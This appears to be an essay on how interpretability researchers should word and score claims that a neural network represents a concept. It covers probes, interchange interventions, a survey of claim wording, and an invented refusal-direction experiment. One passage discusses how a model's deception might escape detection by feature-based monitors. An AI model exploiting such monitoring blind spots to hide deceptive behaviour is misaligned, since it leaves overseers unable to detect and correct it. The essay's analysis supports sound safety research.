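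Eric Schwitzgebel's *In Between* (2001) describes people who are somewhere between believing and not believing something. In one case, a man gradually forgets somebody's name over his lifetime. At some stage it isn't quite accurate to say that he believes the person had that name, or that he doesn't. This differs from being 50% confident, because he might be certain of the name on the days when he remembers it. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* explains believing something as being disposed to act and react as a typical believer would. This account allows for in-between cases because people can match the typical believer in some ways and not in others.

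If belief works like this, it comes in degrees, but a single number describes it badly, because two people could each have half of the typical dispositions and have none in common. In *How In-Between Cases of Belief Differ* (2015), Schwitzgebel also admits that his account cannot easily explain what has gone wrong in many in-between cases. The same difficulty arises for a network that fits a concept only partly.

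### Errors and approximation

Geiger and colleagues accept imperfect fit for a different reason, which is that without it we can't say a network makes mistakes. As with Fodor's case of the horse and the dog, someone who insists on exact fit can redescribe any mistake as correct by replacing the simple circuit with a more complicated one that includes the exception. The network then never misrepresents anything, and on many accounts, a state that can't be wrong about something doesn't represent it.

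The small network with the dead unit h₁ shows how hard it can be to choose between the two circuits. It treats the pair (1, 0) as "same", so the original circuit, with B₁ = [A₁ = A₂], predicts only 75% of the swaps of B₁. The exception is easy to add:

B₁ = [A₁ ≥ A₂]

For inputs of 0 and 1, "the first is at least as large as the second" is false only for (0, 1), and the new circuit predicts the result of every swap. So either the network represents sameness and makes an error on (1, 0), or it represents that relation and makes no errors.

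Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for preferring the less accurate circuit in a case like theirs. It may be simpler, and simpler descriptions tend to predict new cases better. Or the larger system may tend to correct the wrong answer. Simplicity doesn't help with the damaged network, because "at least as large" is about as simple as "the same". New cases count against sameness. If we also allow inputs of 2, the pair (2, 1) leaves h₁ and h₂ at 0, so the network answers "same", as the second circuit predicts. There could still be a case for sameness if the wrong answer tended to be corrected, for instance if the network recovered the right answers with further training. Without evidence of that sort, the only reason to call the answer a mistake is that the network's makers wanted it to detect sameness.

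Dennett would deny that we must always choose. He imagines two gamblers who bet on the next dot in a noisy picture. Jones uses a simple pattern and is wrong about a third of the time. Brown finds some order in what Jones calls noise and is wrong 5% of the time. On one-dollar bets at even odds, Jones gains an average of about 33 cents per bet and Brown gains 90. But if Brown's pattern takes four times as long to work out, Jones makes four bets for each of Brown's and gains about $1.33. Both patterns are real, and the better one depends on how much time there is and how dangerous errors are. This is sensible advice for choosing a description, but it makes a network's mistakes harder to identify, because the network can be wrong under one description and right under the other.

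The argument from error may support degrees, or it may show only that we should tolerate approximation, but it first needs a qualification. Even an exact fit allows some error, because a researcher can set B₂ to the wrong value by hand, as Geiger and colleagues do in one of their examples. The network might also make mistakes on inputs outside the range where the fit is exact. Requiring an exact fit therefore rules out mistakes only when the network runs normally on inputs within that range.

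Tolerating some error is enough to account for those mistakes. A researcher could say that a network represents sameness if and only if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is at least 0.9. A network that scored 0.95 would then fully represent sameness even though it sometimes gets it wrong, just as a clock that runs five minutes slow still fully represents the time.

A degree by itself is less helpful here. If we say only that "the network represents sameness to degree 0.75", we leave open whether the remaining quarter consists of mistakes about sameness or correct answers about something else. To call them mistakes, we have to decide which concept the network should be judged by, and that decision isn't a matter of degree. Once we have made it, a degree is useful for reporting how often the network meets the standard.

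### The case against degrees

One objection to using degrees is that scores from different tests can't be compared. A room's temperature is the same in Celsius or Fahrenheit because a fixed formula converts one into the other. No formula converts an IIA into an AUROC, or a score with a linear map into one with a non-linear map. The network trained to do "and" first matched the rival algorithm with a score of 0.75 using one kind of map and almost perfectly using another. Scores are comparable if the map, the inputs and the measure stay the same, which is enough to compare two layers or two training runs. But "the degree to which the model represents refusal" has no definite value until someone specifies the test.

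Numbers can also suggest more precision than the evidence supports. A score of 0.863 looks exact, but labeling the borderline cases differently might change it by several points, and a different mix of inputs might change it by more. The wording "the model largely represents refusal" depends on the same choices and makes them harder to see. A rounded score with an interval is better than either, though the interval usually covers only sampling error.

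A third objection is that people who act on a claim need a cut-off, for example to decide whether to switch on a monitor. But the right cut-off depends on the decision. A direction that is reliable enough for choosing which conversations to review may be far too unreliable for blocking replies. If a researcher publishes the score and not just a "yes", others can apply a stricter standard than hers. However, a researcher who picks her cut-off after seeing the score can make almost any result a success, so there is a good case for fixing it beforehand even if she publishes the score.

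The most serious objection to stating these claims as a matter of degree is that some are wrong in kind, and giving them a score doesn't correct them. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised. A magnet will reveal the difference, but looking at them or weighing them won't, however carefully it is done. Similarly, more steering experiments measure more precisely how much a direction controls behaviour, but they don't show that the model itself uses the direction. Evidence that it does would have to come from other tests, such as whether the direction still works on new kinds of input and whether changes to it combine as expected with changes elsewhere in the model.

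Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the explanations their evidence leaves open. In a steering experiment on refusal, the quantity could be the change in the refusal rate, the intervention could be adding the direction at one layer, and one remaining explanation would be that the direction mixes refusal with something else. How many explanations a researcher must rule out depends on her purpose. If she wants to sort inputs into two classes, the recovered variables can be linear mixtures of the real ones. For steering, she needs to find the right group of directions, but not to separate the directions within it. To edit a single piece of knowledge, she needs to isolate the individual variable.

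Herrmann and Levinstein give an example of probes that scored highly by detecting the wrong concept. Azaria and Mitchell had trained the probes to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true, using only sentences without negation, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The original probes had probably found something that coincides with truth in sentences without "not", so it would be misleading to say that they had found a representation of truth to degree 0.8. Other coincidences are harder to remove, because any usable test set consists of settled facts, which also tend to be easy to verify online.

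Defenders of degrees can accept all this and use a separate scale for each kind of claim. Beckmann and Queloz do something similar with a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic researchers named after the Golden Gate Bridge. They distinguish three tests:

- **Sensitivity:** the feature is strongly active when the bridge comes up, in several languages and in pictures.
- **Specificity:** it reaches its highest values only for this bridge, though it can be weakly active for similar ones.
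- **Causal efficacy:** when the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge even when someone asked about the most calorific food at McDonald's.

A feature for famous landmarks in general would pass the first test and fail the second. Each test allows for degrees, but a good result on one can't make up for a complete failure on another. Beckmann and Queloz themselves want the debate to move beyond the yes-or-no question of whether language models understand.

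Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raises a problem for both sides in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 post that gives his own views. He accepts that networks represent many concepts as directions, but he doubts that they represent nearly all concepts this way, or that the world divides neatly into simple concepts. For example, it isn't clear whether "dog" is one concept or a compound of all the breeds.

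Smith's main example is the chess program AlphaZero. It may choose one move over another because it searched 200 moves ahead and found that the first leads to better positions. The program in some sense knows that the move is better, but it may not store the reasons anywhere. Smith follows Dennett in calling such knowledge tacit. He also points out that many animals behave as if they were trying to have as many descendants as possible, without representing that goal anywhere. He thinks the same could be true of a model's goals or deceptiveness.

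If so, a low score for the best available direction is hard to interpret. The model may barely represent deception, it may represent deception in a form the map can't find, or its deception may come from many separate habits, with no internal state that stands for deception. "The model represents deception to degree 0.2" suggests the first, and "the model doesn't represent deception" may wrongly reassure people in all three cases. One could instead measure how deceptively the model behaves, much as Schwitzgebel looks at a person's dispositions, but that wouldn't measure an internal state. Smith concludes that searching for features may be a perfectly good way to find examples of worrying representations, but he is deeply sceptical that a catalogue of features could prove a model safe.

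### How researchers word their claims

The survey by Joshi and colleagues shows how often the kind of claim is unclear. Claude Opus 4.5, under human oversight, extracted the 186 claims from the 50 papers and placed each on Pearl's causal ladder twice, once for what the method can establish and once for what the wording suggests. For wording, "predicts" is on the lowest step, "mediates" is on the middle one, and "encodes" and "represents" are on the highest. A claim has a gap if its wording ranks above its method. For example, a researcher who trains a probe and writes that the model "encodes" refusal has made a claim with a gap of two steps.

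Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one step and 23 had a gap of two. In total, 53.5% had a gap (95% interval about 44% to 63%). Some of these gaps depended only on a conventional verb or on the word "the", as in "the circuit". Without them, the figure is 47.0%.

Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, rated the same claims from the same instructions. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They had set a standard of 0.6 in advance, and alpha was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% in DeepSeek V3's ratings to 65.6% in Mistral Large's. It was only 41.9% in Claude Opus 4.5's ratings from a fixed prompt. "About half" is therefore a rough estimate, and the models may also share biases,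 since their training data probably included many of the same papers.

The raters agreed least in their confidence ratings, with an alpha of 0.11. In the original ratings, Claude's average confidence was 4.9 out of 5 for claims without a gap and 4.0 for claims with a gap of two steps. Because the raters agreed so little, this difference may only reflect how Claude uses the scale, rather than claims with large gaps being harder to classify.

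The survey measures how a reader could take a claim, not what the researchers meant, and it treats "may encode" the same as "encodes". Even Joshi and colleagues use "encodes" inconsistently. The survey's instructions put it on the highest step, while their checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. By the checklist, the probe result about refusal would have no gap between claim and evidence. This inconsistency supports their complaint that the field lacks a settled vocabulary. They warn against citing the survey as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy.

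Stating a degree wouldn't close these gaps, because "encodes" is as ambiguous in "the model encodes refusal to degree 0.86" as it is in "the model encodes refusal". Choosing verbs that describe what happened in the experiment is more promising. Joshi and colleagues praise the paper on Gemini's probes by Kramár and colleagues for doing this, because it makes claims about how well the probes perform and not about what Gemini encodes.

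### Three ways to report one result

An invented experiment shows what a reader can learn from a single score, a threshold and a profile. A researcher thinks that one direction in a chat model carries the decision to refuse. She takes a request that the model answers, replaces its position along the direction with that of another request, the source, and checks whether the model's choice to answer or decline now matches its choice for the source. She makes 1,000 swaps for each of four kinds of source request. Within each kind, the model declines half of the requests and answers the other half, so a direction with no effect would score 50%.

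| Source requests | Swaps with the predicted outcome |
|---|---|
| Plainly worded, some harmful and some harmless | 96% |
| The same, but set in a story | 91% |
| Harmless, but with alarming words | 93% |
| Harmless, some with a necessary detail missing | 64% |
| All four kinds | 86% |

She also finds a second direction, perpendicular to the first, that scores 84% overall. Before the experiment, she decided to claim a representation only if the overall score minus the margin of error was at least 80%. With 4,000 independent swaps, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about two points at 95% confidence, so the first direction passes.

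As a **single score**, her report would be: "The model represents its decision to refuse to degree 0.86."

With the **threshold**, it would be: "The model represents its decision to refuse, by the standard of 80% that we set before the experiment."

Stated as a **profile**, the claim would be "Copying one direction made the model decline or answer as predicted in 91% to 96% of swaps for three kinds of request, but in only 64% when the reason for declining was a missing detail. A direction with no effect gives 50%. A second direction worked almost as well, and we tested only one model, in English."

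A degree, a threshold and a yes or no correspond roughly to three attitudes towards noise that Dennett describes. Sometimes we want to know every exception to a pattern, sometimes we only care how many there are, and sometimes we ignore them.

The single score makes it easy to compare this model with a later version on the same test. But a direction that worked on 86% of every kind of request would get the same score, and a reader who cares about missing details would want to know whether this direction works equally well on every kind. Saying that the model "represents" the concept also doesn't specify whether other directions would work.

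The threshold keeps a researcher from adjusting her standard to fit her result, but the result still depends on which inputs she chooses. If half the swaps had used requests with missing details, the overall score would have been just under 79%, and she would have had to report that the same model doesn't represent its decision to refuse. A reader of the threshold report also can't tell a narrow pass from a near-perfect fit.

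The profile lets readers work out the score for their own mix of requests and see where the direction fails. It also follows Joshi and colleagues' checklist, which includes stating the remaining alternatives and the limits of the claim. One practical disadvantage is that journalists and other researchers will shorten it, probably to "the model has a refusal direction". Another is that a researcher who can choose the rows after seeing the data can leave out those with poor results, or divide the requests until some group scores well.

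She can prevent this by fixing the rows and their thresholds in advance. At the same 80% threshold, the first three rows pass and the fourth fails. Hoeffding's margin is now about five points per row, because each row has only 1,000 swaps and she is testing four at once. She could then summarize the results as a yes and a no: "One direction controls refusals of requests that are harmful or sound harmful, but not refusals because of missing details." Readers who need a different cut-off can find the degrees in the table.
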